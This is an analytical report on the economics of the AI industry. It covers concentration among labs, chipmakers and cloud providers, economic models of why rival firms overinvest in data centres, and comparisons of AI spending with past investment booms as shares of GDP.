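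Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that such economies of scale push the market towards concentration, as do economies of scope, the savings from using one product for many purposes. A model that writes software can also answer legal questions or summarise medical notes, so a single development budget serves many industries. They warn that the market could tip, with one firm's advantages reinforcing each other until its rivals can no longer catch up. *AI monopolies*, the journal *Economic Policy*'s summary of the paper, gives the cost of computing and the amount of data needed for training as the main reasons.

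Experiments probably account for most of the cost barrier to building frontier models, since many companies could afford a final training run. A company that waits for the leaders' results to leak or be published can avoid much of that expense.

### Scarce chips and power

Huxiu reports that hyperscalers have been expanding data centres faster than chip supply has grown. In a shortage, customers who commit early and in large amounts get most of the supply. Anthropic has promised $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. A start-up cannot credibly sign a contract on that scale. It has to buy at short notice, which Anthropic told investors is significantly more expensive.

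Electricity also raises the cost of entry. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes (Epoch AI). Amazon has already committed to supply computing on its Trainium chips to OpenAI (2 gigawatts) and Anthropic (5 gigawatts), beginning to ramp up in 2027 (Wachter and Wachter).

Smaller companies have so far had some room, because the leading labs probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But the two biggest independent labs are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, and the top labs' share could grow much larger within a few years, according to Epoch AI. After that, the labs could add computing power only as fast as the industry produces chips, and any extra chips for one lab would have to come from another customer.

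### Revenue and the next model

A lab with a better model attracts more customers, and their payments help it raise money from investors. It spends the money on computing power to develop the next model. If each step worked reliably, the lab with the most revenue would pull further ahead every year.

Anthropic's rise is evidence that an early lead in money and chips does not always protect a company from rivals. Figures from You and Bye imply that OpenAI had more than twice Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2026, and Epoch AI's central estimates put its computing power nearly 50% higher. Anthropic, whose product many customers preferred, still overtook OpenAI within about seven months.

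The same figures also show how hard it would be for a newcomer to join them. The two labs' combined revenue more than tripled between January and August, and a company starting from zero would have to raise from investors what they now partly earn from customers. Revenue therefore helps keep others out of the leading group, though it does not settle which lab is ahead. The large companies' contest for dominant positions also helps keep newcomers out, because it makes each company unwilling to spend less than its rivals.

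### Partnerships between labs and cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic could not have paid for their early computing from sales, so they turned to the cloud companies. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the companies in three partnerships to provide information for a market study: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment. All three cloud companies were also developing their own models, so each lab was renting its most important input from a competitor.

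Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said partnerships between large technology companies and AI startups could "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and reveal sensitive information (FTC). Lock-in arises when a lab has built its software around one company's chips or has promised to spend its money with that company. Part of the investment then returns to the investor as payment for computing. Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* gives Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI as an example. The partnerships may also leave less computing power and fewer engineers available to other developers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025).

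The staff report found no violation of the law, and two of the five commissioners agreed with only part of it. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chair days later. He stressed in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. The law firm Troutman considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

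It is hard to say whether the partnerships have made the market more concentrated, because without them the main challengers to Google in frontier models might have run out of money. The labs have also become less dependent on any one partner since the staff finished their work. Anthropic now buys computing from Microsoft and SpaceX as well as Amazon and Google, and OpenAI uses Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon as well as Microsoft. Having more suppliers gives the labs more bargaining power, but most of the money they spend renting computing still goes to the same few cloud companies.

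### Open-weight models, prices and switching

Since January 2026, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on an index that combines many tests (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The gap in scores is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In November 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight field a month later, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On December 1, Amazon released another open-weight model, Ergo. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If that ratio applies to each attempt, a solved task costs about seven and a half times as much with Claude. Many customers would accept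 more failures to save that much. Others would not, because finding and repairing a mistake can cost far more than the computing.

Open weights limit what the leaders can charge, since customers can get the abilities of a slightly older model almost for free. But open models have not yet stopped the leaders from growing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled while open models were about four months behind, so many customers pay for the newest model even when a cheaper one is nearly as good. Running open models also requires chips, and the hyperscalers own most of those. Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by renting out the computers that run it.

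Price competition began before these releases. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of the two economists' paper, describes evidence that includes prices near the cost of serving customers and a new company that reached the top group within 17 months. Economists call such pricing Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of the next sale. Customers benefit, but the firms have nothing left to pay for development. In the example of the two labs, a price of $60 would leave both $9 billion short every year. Only a company with other income or patient investors could go on for long, so fierce price competition now may lead to fewer competitors later.

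Switching between AI models is fairly easy at present. The big cloud providers offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others side by side, according to Epoch AI, so a business can often try a different model without changing its cloud provider. It still has to check that its software works with the new model.

The lead also changes hands quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on October 28, 2026. Three weeks later, the firm placed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top, and Parekh gave Anthropic and OpenAI equal scores at the end of November. But all of these models come from three companies. The changes show that the three compete hard with one another, but very few others may be able to join them.

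### What would make concentration last

Chipmaking is likely to stay concentrated the longest. New designs can take sales from Nvidia within a few years, but many of them need the same TSMC production lines.

Concentration among the labs depends heavily on whether open-weight models stay four months behind. Followers save money by learning from published work and sometimes by training on answers from the leaders' models. The leaders could widen the gap by blocking such training or keeping their best models for their own researchers. If AI speeds up research as much as METR found at Anthropic, a lab that withheld its best model could pull ahead while the public rankings still looked close.

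Higher switching costs would help the leaders too. An AI agent that has spent a year learning a company's files and procedures would be harder to replace than a chatbot, unless the customer could move those records to another supplier.

Korinek and Vipra also point to vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. Google has its own chips, data centres, lab and consumer products. OpenAI is designing a chip, and Anthropic has begun to buy its own chips. An integrated company avoids paying its suppliers' profit margins. If it also sells to rivals, it can charge them more or serve them last when chips are short, so concentration at one stage can spread to the next.

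A surplus of computing power would reduce concentration, at least at first. Rents would fall, long contracts would become a burden, and a new lab could start more cheaply. The most indebted owners would then be in trouble. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, already expects many of the newer cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or sell out (Haranas), as happened after earlier booms.

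## Why rival companies invest so much at once

A surplus of computing power would hurt the companies that built it, and each can see its rivals building. Even so, the five largest hyperscalers have all kept raising their spending. Economists explain this in different ways and disagree about whether it is a mistake.

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models the spending in *The AI investment race* as a race for a few dominant positions. Geng Li (2026) of the US Federal Reserve Board, in *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, describes investors who can find out how large a new technology is only by building it. Wachter and Wachter assume that the spending is worthwhile and calculate how much AI must raise productivity to justify it.

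Overinvestment usually means building so much capacity that later revenue cannot cover its cost plus the yearly return that shareholders and lenders demand. Rungcharoenkitkul instead compares investment with the amount that would be efficient for society as a whole. Companies can invest more than that amount and still make a profit.

### A simple contest

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Several equal companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's share of the prize equals its share of their total spending, X. A company that spends x makes

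profit = V × x/X − x

One more dollar raises the company's share of the prize by (X − x)/X². The company therefore keeps spending until V(X − x)/X² = 1, when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of prize. With n equal companies, each spends X/n, and the condition becomes

X = V(n − 1)/n

Four companies competing for a $1,000 billion prize spend $750 billion in total, or $187.5 billion each. Each expects $250 billion of the prize and a profit of $62.5 billion. If the prize turns out to be 30% smaller, they share $700 billion after spending $750 billion and lose $50 billion between them. Each company still acted rationally, since its spending was its best response to the others'.

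When n companies compete, the prize can be smaller than expected by a fraction 1/n before they lose money as a group. That margin is 25% for four companies and 10% for ten.

All four would be better off if they all spent half as much. They would still split the prize the same way, and each would make $156 billion instead of $62.5 billion. But if one company halves its spending alone, it gets only 14% of the prize, and its profit falls to $49 billion. An agreement among them to spend less would solve the problem, but it would risk breaking antitrust law.

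Spending also depends on how many companies can win. A 1996 paper by Derek Clark and Christian Riis, which *The AI investment race* cites, gives a formula for contests with several winners. If the $1,000 billion is split into two positions worth $500 billion each, and a company that misses the first can still win the second, the four companies spend about $583 billion. With three equal positions, they spend about $361 billion. Companies will therefore spend much more if they expect one or two winners than if they expect most of them to survive, even if the total prize is the same.

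### The race for dominant positions

Rungcharoenkitkul models investment as a contest that unfolds over time and in which the winners take most of the market. Companies choose how much to invest and how early to commit, and they fund part of this investment with debt and with stakes in one another.

A company that waits to build can learn whether demand is strong before it spends, but it may lose customers to rivals that build first. Suppose a $100 billion data centre will earn $160 billion if AI succeeds and $60 billion if it doesn't, with equal odds. Building now brings an expected profit of $10 billion. A company with no rivals would do better to wait and build only if AI succeeds, for an expected profit of $30 billion. But if rivals that build now will take many of the customers, a late data centre might earn only $110 billion even if AI succeeds. Waiting then brings an expected profit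 of only $5 billion, so every company builds now. If AI doesn't succeed, each loses $40 billion that it would have kept by waiting. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, too, the rush for a head start makes a bust more likely.

Shortages can strengthen the pressure to commit early. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* warns that companies facing scarce chips, electricity and grid equipment may secure future capacity by signing long contracts that leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

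Debt makes a bust more expensive. AI chips have few other uses, so a company forced to sell them must sell mainly to other AI companies, which are short of money at the same time. Economists call such a sale at a low price a fire sale. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $7 billion of borrowed money, cannot pay its lenders, and has to sell the chips for $5 billion. Its owners lose their $3 billion and its lenders lose $2 billion. If it had borrowed only $2 billion, it might have been able to keep the chips and rent them out cheaply until demand recovered. In the model, losses from fire sales grow with debt.

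Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level under cautious assumptions, and about three times that level if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra customers. If these ratios applied to the $755 billion forecast for the five companies in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $500 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second. These amounts are only a rough guide, because the model covers the whole race, not one year's spending.

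In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and only strong productivity gains from the technology can sustain a boom.

The BIS report also uses the model to estimate the AI industry's surplus, which is revenue minus investment and debt payments, if total investment between 2025 and 2030 is $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. In the good case, AI earns its full expected revenue, while in the bad case productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing unwinds. The surplus shrinks as spending rises and could turn negative in the bad case. Wachter and Wachter forecast that the five largest companies alone will have spent more than $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027, which would put the industry inside this range three years before the period ends.

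### How one company's failure spreads

The competing companies are also one another's customers, suppliers and shareholders. Rungcharoenkitkul models these financial ties as a network and finds that one company's failure can cause others to fail, especially when a few companies hold most of the ties.

If a lab runs out of money, a cloud company that owns part of it and rents it computing power loses both the rent it expected and the value of its shares. The cloud company then orders fewer chips, so the chipmaker's sales fall. The chips the lab had been renting return to the market and lower rents for other chip owners, including a neocloud that never dealt with the lab. If that neocloud borrowed against its chips, its lenders may refuse to renew the loans. Each company might have survived its own loss if the other losses had not come at the same time.

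The BIS report notes that engineering and construction contractors have comparatively weak balance sheets, so a pause in orders from the hyperscalers could quickly leave them unable to pay their debts. Some data-centre leases also let the tenant leave early.

The speed of a collapse would also depend on who had lent the money. Zhang Tao, the Bank for International Settlements' representative for Asia and the Pacific, said that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Much of the money comes from hedge funds and private lenders, which regulators watch less closely than they watch banks.

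### Weak points of the contest model

The estimate depends on what counts as a benefit. The BIS report's surplus counts revenue, which leaves out anything customers gain beyond the price they pay. A second invented example shows how much this matters. In the simple contest the prize was fixed, but here more capacity brings in more revenue. Each 1% fall in price raises the use of computing by about 2%. A single company that owned the whole industry would build much less than four rivals would:

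| Who decides how much to build | Capacity, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Joint profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company that owns everything | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Four competing companies | 766 | 875 | 109 |
| A planner who also counts customers' gains | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the example, the four rivals build about three times as much as a single owner would to maximize their combined profits, but about a quarter less than would be best for companies and customers together. If demand is less elastic, so that a 1% fall in price raises use by only about 1.25%, the rivals build 5.7 times as much as the single owner would. Rungcharoenkitkul's results show an effect in the same direction, though the sizes given here come from the example's own assumptions.

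His estimate of 1.5 therefore depends on how fully the social return includes customers' gains. Low prices and cheap open-weight models suggest that customers keep much of the value. But when several labs secretly pay for nearly identical experiments, customers gain little from the repetition. A large share of the labs' computing goes on experiments, and the contest model fits this spending better than it fits spending on data centres that rent out capacity to anyone.

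Another uncertain assumption is that the winners keep their positions. The lead among the labs has already changed hands, and open-weight models are only months behind. If each lead lasts a year, winning the current race is worth less than a permanent monopoly. Companies would spend less if they understood this, and otherwise would waste even more than the model implies.

Companies' commitments can also be less firm than those in the model. Microsoft, for example, can slow its purchases of processors if demand weakens. But buildings, power contracts and the labs' long-term commitments to rent computing capacity are much harder to cancel.

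### Learning by investing

Li's model assumes a single representative company and leaves rivalry almost entirely out of the explanation. He first developed it in 2007 to explain the IT boom of the 1990s.

In the model, a new technology can raise productivity by a factor A, but only if companies install enough new capital to use it. Once they do, all capital becomes more productive, including old machines. A new computer network, for example, makes existing factories and offices more useful as more of the economy connects to it.

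If K₀ is the capital stock before the breakthrough and α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, then output is

Y = K₀^(α−1) × K, while K is below K*
Y = A × K^α, once K reaches K*

K* is the amount of capital needed to use the technology fully. It equals K₀ × A^(1/(1−α)). Below K*, doubling capital doubles output, because the extra capital both produces things and spreads the technology. Above K*, each extra machine adds less than the one before. With α = 1/3, a technology that doubles productivity (A = 2) requires about 2.83 times as much capital.

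Investors do not know A. They build, then compare output with what the first equation predicts. If output matches the prediction, they have not yet passed K* and know only that A is larger than (K/K₀)^(1−α). If output falls short, they have passed K* and can calculate A exactly.

Take a technology with A = 2, and set capital and output before the breakthrough to 100. The sizes of the investments in this illustration are invented:

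| Capital | Output predicted if the technology has more to give | Actual output | What investors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150 | A is above 1.31 |
| 220 | 220 | 220 | A is above 1.69 |
| 340 | 340 | 301 | A is 2 |

Investment rises from 50 to 70 to 120 over three rounds, and every result before the last is encouraging. Investors find out only after the third round that they needed 283 units of capital and have 340, about 20% too much.

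The investment was worth the risk because stopping too early loses much more than going slightly too far. With α = 1/3, capital below K* earns three times the interest rate, because it spreads the technology as well as producing goods. When capital reaches 340, which is above K*, the last unit earns only about 12% less than the interest rate. A careful investor will therefore accept a good chance of overshooting.

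### When investment speeds up

Whether investment accelerates depends on what investors believe about A before they start. Li describes the beliefs with a probability distribution, where φ(A) is its density and Φ(A) is the probability that the technology's true size is at most A. The hazard rate is

H(A) = φ(A) / (1 − Φ(A))

It measures how likely the technology's limit is to lie just ahead, given that investors have not reached it yet. Investment accelerates if, for every A and every γ greater than 1,

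H(γA) / H(A) < 1/γ

With γ = 2, this means that the hazard must fall by more than half each time the known size of the technology doubles, so the chance that the technology gives out within the next 10% of growth must keep falling as it grows. The beliefs of investors who think AI cannot raise productivity more than fivefold do not meet this condition, because they expect the technology to be more likely to give out as productivity nears that limit. The condition fits the beliefs of people who think AI may go much further than anyone can now see, for instance because it could automate research itself, since each success makes a still larger one seem more likely to them.

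Li's example is the truncated Cauchy distribution, φ(A) = 2 / (π[1 + (A − 1)²]) for A above 1, which makes very large values of A unusually likely. Under this distribution, investors who know that A is above 3 see an 11.5% chance that it is below 3.3, and those who know that A is above 10 see a 9.9% chance that it is below 11.

The example meets the condition only when A is above about 2.5. The hazard rate is about 0.64 at both A = 1 and A = 2, but the condition requires it to more than halve between them. Investment can still accelerate at lower values of A, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the theorem does not cover the early stage of a boom under these beliefs.

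In a numerical version from 2007, a large enough breakthrough produced a boom in investment and output that lasted nine years before companies overshot. Li thinks the dotcom years fit the pattern. Expectations for IT rose through the 1990s, investment rose with them, and the boom left behind unused fibre-optic cable. He does not conclude that governments should restrain AI investment to prevent the same thing.

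The model assumes that capital never wears out, whereas Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years. At that rate, the 20% excess in the example would disappear in about eight months if companies bought nothing new. That is faster than the excess cleared after the telecom boom, but eight months without orders would be a disaster for chipmakers.

Investors in the model also see the results of one round before they pay for the next. But AI companies order chips and lease buildings before the previous year's equipment has produced much revenue, so they would notice the limit later and overshoot it by more. K* also changes over time, because algorithmic progress keeps changing how much computing a given capability needs.

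Finally, the model holds only if investors' beliefs match the true odds. If investors are too optimistic from the start, the overshoot is an ordinary mistake. Li suggests that a winner-takes-all race among several companies could also produce an economy-wide boom, and that this looks more like AI today. Both explanations can be true, since each company may learn from its own results while also fearing that a rival will win the race.

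### Productivity implied by the spending

Wachter and Wachter reason in the opposite direction, from spending to productivity. They assume that companies invest until another dollar would not be worth spending, and use the amount invested to estimate the productivity the companies expect. Economists call this revealed preference.

The model economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Output in each is z^(1−α) × K^α, where z is productivity and K is capital. In the AI sector, capital has to earn a 15% return and replace the 25% of its value that it loses each year, so the last $100 of equipment must bring in $40 a year. The best amount of capital is then proportional to productivity, so companies that want 2.7 times as much capital as before must think productivity is also 2.7 times as high.

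The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, the capital stock was 155/0.25 = $620 billion. Their spending from 2024 to 2027, including the authors' estimate for 2027, comes to $2,452 billion. This has to pay for equipment that wears out as well as for the larger stock, so if m is the rise in productivity,

m = (2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

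Raising the capital stock from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion takes roughly $1,050 billion. The remaining $1,400 billion replaces old equipment over the four years, so more than half of the spending does not add to the stock.

The required return cancels out, so the estimate is the same whether investors demand 10% or 15%, as long as the rate does not change during the boom. Other assumptions matter more. If equipment loses only 15% of its value a year, because buildings last much longer than chips, the estimated rise in productivity is about 2.2 times. With the original 25% annual loss, it is about 2.4 times if 2027 spending only matches the $755 billion forecast for 2026.

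The figure refers only to the AI sector, which produced about 3% of the economy's output before the boom. A sector that small can nearly triple its productivity without changing the whole economy much.

### Growth scenarios

To look beyond 2027, the authors add the possibility of further jumps in productivity, each as large as the first. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030, which gives three scenarios:

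| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Addition to GDP | Yearly AI investment afterwards, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 1,186 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 3,192 |

The addition to GDP comes on top of ordinary growth, once the capital stock has caught up. The 50% figure was chosen because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and was not estimated from data. The probabilities in the table therefore show what follows from that uncertainty and are not forecasts.

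Even the moderate scenario is more optimistic than some earlier estimates. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Task-based studies such as his add up the time that AI saves on particular tasks. The BIS report cites savings of 20% to 50% on individual tasks, but the average saving is smaller once researchers include the work that AI does not yet help with. Acemoglu's estimate predates most of the recent gains in AI's abilities.

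Spending could fall sharply even if the companies were right about the initial jump in investment. In the moderate scenario, AI investment settles at $441 billion a year, about 40% of the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. The companies would have built the capital they needed and would only have to replace it as it wore out. The drop in orders might look like a collapse, but the earlier investment would still have paid for itself.

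In the same model, companies can also build too much while acting rationally. In its simplest version, which ignores construction delays, companies raise their capital to $2,966 billion by 2029 because another jump might be coming. If none comes, they need only $1,763 billion. They then hold about two thirds more than they can use profitably, even though their bet, like that of Li's investors, was reasonable when they made it.

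### The assumption that companies are right on average

This whole calculation depends on the companies' spending being worth what it costs. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the calculation shows what managers believe and cannot show that they are correct. They write that if customers turn out to be unwilling to pay for more AI, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

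They also recognise that a race could inflate the estimate, because the market shares that companies hope to win may add up to more than 100%. To test this, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, with Meta at 2.5, Alphabet at 3.1 and Microsoft at 3.6.

The test shows that the result does not depend on any single company's spending. But it does not remove the effect of competition, because each company's figure still includes any sales it hopes to take from rivals. A company that expects to double its market share has a reason to double its capital even if AI does not improve.

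Rungcharoenkitkul's ratios allow a rough correction. If the companies are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, only about $1,635 billion of the $2,452 billion reflects the technology's value, and the implied rise in productivity falls from 2.7 times to 1.9 times. If they are investing three times the efficient amount, it falls to 1.2 times. The models measure investment differently, so these figures are only rough. But they show that the race between companies and the value of the technology could each explain some of the same spending, and the amount spent is not enough to separate the two effects.

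Spending could also understate what AI can do if managers are too cautious or if companies with few competitors hold back capacity to keep prices high. Deliberate restraint looks like the less likely problem at present, because five companies are building at once.

### What would tell the explanations apart

| Model | Why companies spend so much | Overinvestment | What the result depends on most |
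|---|---|---|---|
| Rungcharoenkitkul | Each wants one of a few dominant positions | About 1.5 times the efficient level, or about 3 if demand is less elastic | Winners keep most of the market |
| Li | Each success raises hopes for the technology | Possible, and visible only afterwards | Investors think very large gains are possible, and their odds are right |
| Wachter and Wachter | AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7 times | None on average, by assumption, though a bet on further jumps can fail | Companies know what the spending is worth |

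Companies often raise their spending plans within days of one another, but this is weak evidence of a race. They report their results in the same weeks and see the same growth in demand, so any of the explanations could produce the pattern. The simple contest also doesn't predict that companies copy one another. With four equal companies, if three of them spend an extra $3 billion in total, the fourth's best response is to spend about $1 billion less, because its chances of winning have worsened. A better test would look at how rivals respond to an event that affects only one company, such as a delay at one of its suppliers.

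The price of renting computing power is more useful evidence. If companies can fill new data centres without cutting rents much, demand is elastic, and the contest model's lower estimate is more plausible than its higher one. Falling rents and idle chips would make the higher estimate more plausible. In October 2026 computing power was still scarce, but much of the equipment on order was not yet running, so it is too early to tell.

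Good results today are also little help in predicting when a boom of Li's kind will end. In his model, output grows exactly as expected until companies pass the limit, so a boom about to overshoot looks the same as one with years left to run. The labs' rapid revenue growth in 2026 resembles the early rounds of the example. The first warning would be a revenue shortfall at several companies at once after new capacity opened.

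The pattern of losses would help to distinguish learning from rivalry as reasons for the investment. If the technology reaches its limit, returns should fall across the industry. If the companies have been competing for a few positions, a few should earn high returns while the others write off much of what they built, even though AI itself has done well. Companies publish their depreciation and any large write-offs, but Google and Meta do not report their AI labs' profits separately, which will make the comparison harder.

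Wachter and Wachter's estimate will be easier to check around 2030, when the main investments should have had time to produce output. At their assumed values, the AI sector's yearly output would rise from about $740 billion before the boom to about $2 trillion after the first jump. If spending dropped to around $440 billion a year and output stayed at about $2 trillion, the companies would have been right about the first jump and finished building. If output stayed well below $2 trillion, they would have overestimated the technology, their own share of it, or both.

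## The size of the spending against past investment waves

Economists usually compare investment waves by dividing a year's spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in that year. This puts the railways of the 1840s and the data centres of the 2020s on one scale. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest hyperscalers' spending was 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and will reach 2.4% in 2026.

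Some writers who use this scale rank the AI build-out above every earlier American infrastructure boom, while others rank it well below the railroads. Few of them have made arithmetic errors, and the rankings differ mainly because the writers disagree about whether to use a boom's peak year or its average, which companies and equipment to count, and whether to include American companies' spending abroad.

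### Railways

British railway companies invested £44 million in 1847, according to The Property Chronicle. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012) puts the country's GDP in those years at £460 million to £600 million, so railway investment was between 7.3% and 9.6% of GDP. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of GDP and half of all investment in the country. The 7% figure is the cautious one, since it is about the share implied by Odlyzko's highest GDP estimate.

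Published estimates of American railroad investment range from about 2% to 6% of GDP, and a single set of historical figures can produce nearly all of that range, depending on the years chosen. In October 2025, the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox divided the yearly railroad investment figures from economist Melville Ulmer's 1960 book by modern estimates of nineteenth-century GDP. Railroad investment averaged 2.4% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. It came close to 6% near the start of that period and fell to 0.3% in the depression after the financial crisis of 1893.

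The 6% figure has since been cited more widely than the 2.4% figure. Tunguz, who writes a blog on technology and finance, lists 6% for 1870 in a table of large American projects and cites Ulmer through an investment firm. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom Fox quotes, gave 6% for railroads in the late 1800s, applying the figure for one exceptional year to the whole era.

An article from Columbia Business School mistakenly describes average AI spending of 2.8% of GDP as larger than the railroad boom at its peak. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the paper behind the article, compared that 2.8% with the railroad average of 2.4% for 1865 to 1890. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft gives 2.24% for 1870 to 1890, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). He told Brookings that the railroad figure may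 be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that railroad construction averaged roughly 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and peaked at $400 million a year, or nearly 5%, in the early 1870s. His peak implies a GDP of a little over $8 billion, so a 6% share would be almost $500 million. Locomotives and rolling stock might explain part of the gap, since Ahamed refers only to construction, but he does not list what he counts.

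The average of 2.2% to 2.5% of GDP is more reliable than the peak of 5% to 6%, which is a reasonable figure for a year or two around 1870. Three writers reach the average using slightly different years and definitions, though they may share some historical data, and an error in one year's GDP barely changes a twenty-year average. A fair comparison with another boom matches peak with peak and average with average.

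### Electricity, cars and telecom

Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft puts investment in electricity at an average of 1.1% of GDP from 1905 to 1925, a period that ends halfway through the boom of the 1920s. The figure for the peak year would be higher. The draft also gives 1.6% of GDP for the interstate highways between 1956 and 1973, which governments paid for.

Investment in cars is harder to compare with other waves. Ahamed lists cars among the causes of the investment surge of the 1920s but gives no share of GDP. A chart by the fund manager Vanguard includes car manufacturing only after the Second World War. The national accounts also count a family's car purchase as consumption, so an investment figure would include car factories but leave out most of what Americans spent on cars.

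Three published estimates put telecom spending at its peak, around 2000, at different shares of GDP. Kedrosky uses 1.0%, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, uses 1.2% in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), and Wachter and Wachter use about 1.5%. Telecom service companies spent $121 billion in 2000, when GDP was a little more than $10 trillion, which gives the 1.2%. A share of 1.5% would require about $30 billion more, which would have to come from a wider definition of telecom spending, such as one that includes network equipment that other businesses bought.

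Averages are lower still. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives 0.8% for 1996 to 2003, and the September draft gives 1.10% for the same years. The later figure is more than a third higher, so the definition or the data must have changed. He said in the Brookings interview that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases.

### AI's share, worked several ways

The four largest hyperscalers' October guidance for 2026 has a midpoint of $730 billion. Wachter and Wachter project US GDP of $31.5 trillion for the year, which makes the share 2.3%. Small changes in what counts move it a long way:

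| What counts in 2026 | $ billion | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms, all spending | 730 | 2.3% |
| Four firms, if three quarters is for AI | 550 | 1.7% |
| Four firms, if half is in the United States | 365 | 1.2% |
| Five firms, adding Oracle | 795 | 2.5% |
| Five firms, minus what they spent in 2022 | 640 | 2.0% |
| Five firms, xAI and the neoclouds | 890 | 2.8% |

The three-quarters figure is an assumption, because the companies do not publish their total AI spending. It is close to the share of the five firms' spending that exceeds its 2022 level.

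Dividing worldwide spending by American GDP inflates the ratio, because some of the money builds data centres in other countries. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, and quote Microsoft's president as saying that more than half of the $80 billion the company planned to spend in its 2025 financial year would go there. But halving the ratio would understate investment in the United States, because the hyperscalers' accounts omit some of what other companies build there, including data centres that developers own and lease out.

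National accounts avoid the problem of geography because they record investment inside the country, whoever makes it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses them to estimate spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2½% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. This total includes ordinary office computers and telephone networks, so Furman also measures how far the spending exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

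The 1.3% figure is probably the best available estimate of how much the AI boom has added to US investment. The 2½% figure is more comparable to the telecom and railroad shares, which cover all of those industries' spending, including what they would have spent without a boom.

The choice of GDP estimate matters less. Furman's figures imply an economy of about $33.6 trillion, somewhat larger than Wachter and Wachter projected. The four firms' share would then be 2.2%.

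For 2025, Wachter and Wachter give 1.2% of GDP and Slok gives 1.4%, a gap that comes mostly from the choice between fiscal and calendar years. With every firm on calendar years, the five-firm total is about $413 billion, which is also 1.4% of GDP. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements counted only data centres and computer and chip factories in the United States and got 1% for mid-2025.

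Forecasts for 2027 vary more. Slok reports that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend 3.1% of GDP, and Wachter and Wachter estimate 3.4%. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting to expect $1.4 trillion of AI infrastructure investment in the United States, according to Free Press Journal's *US AI Infrastructure Investment Set To Surpass $1.4 Trillion Next Year* (2026). That would be 4.3% of GDP. He put 2026 investment at $800 billion, in line with other estimates, so his forecast implies a 75% rise in one year.

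### The waves side by side

| Wave | Share of GDP | What is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% | Railway investment, peak year | FocusEconomics; Odlyzko |
| US railroads, early 1870s | 5–6% | Railroad investment, peak year | Ahamed; Advisor Perspectives |
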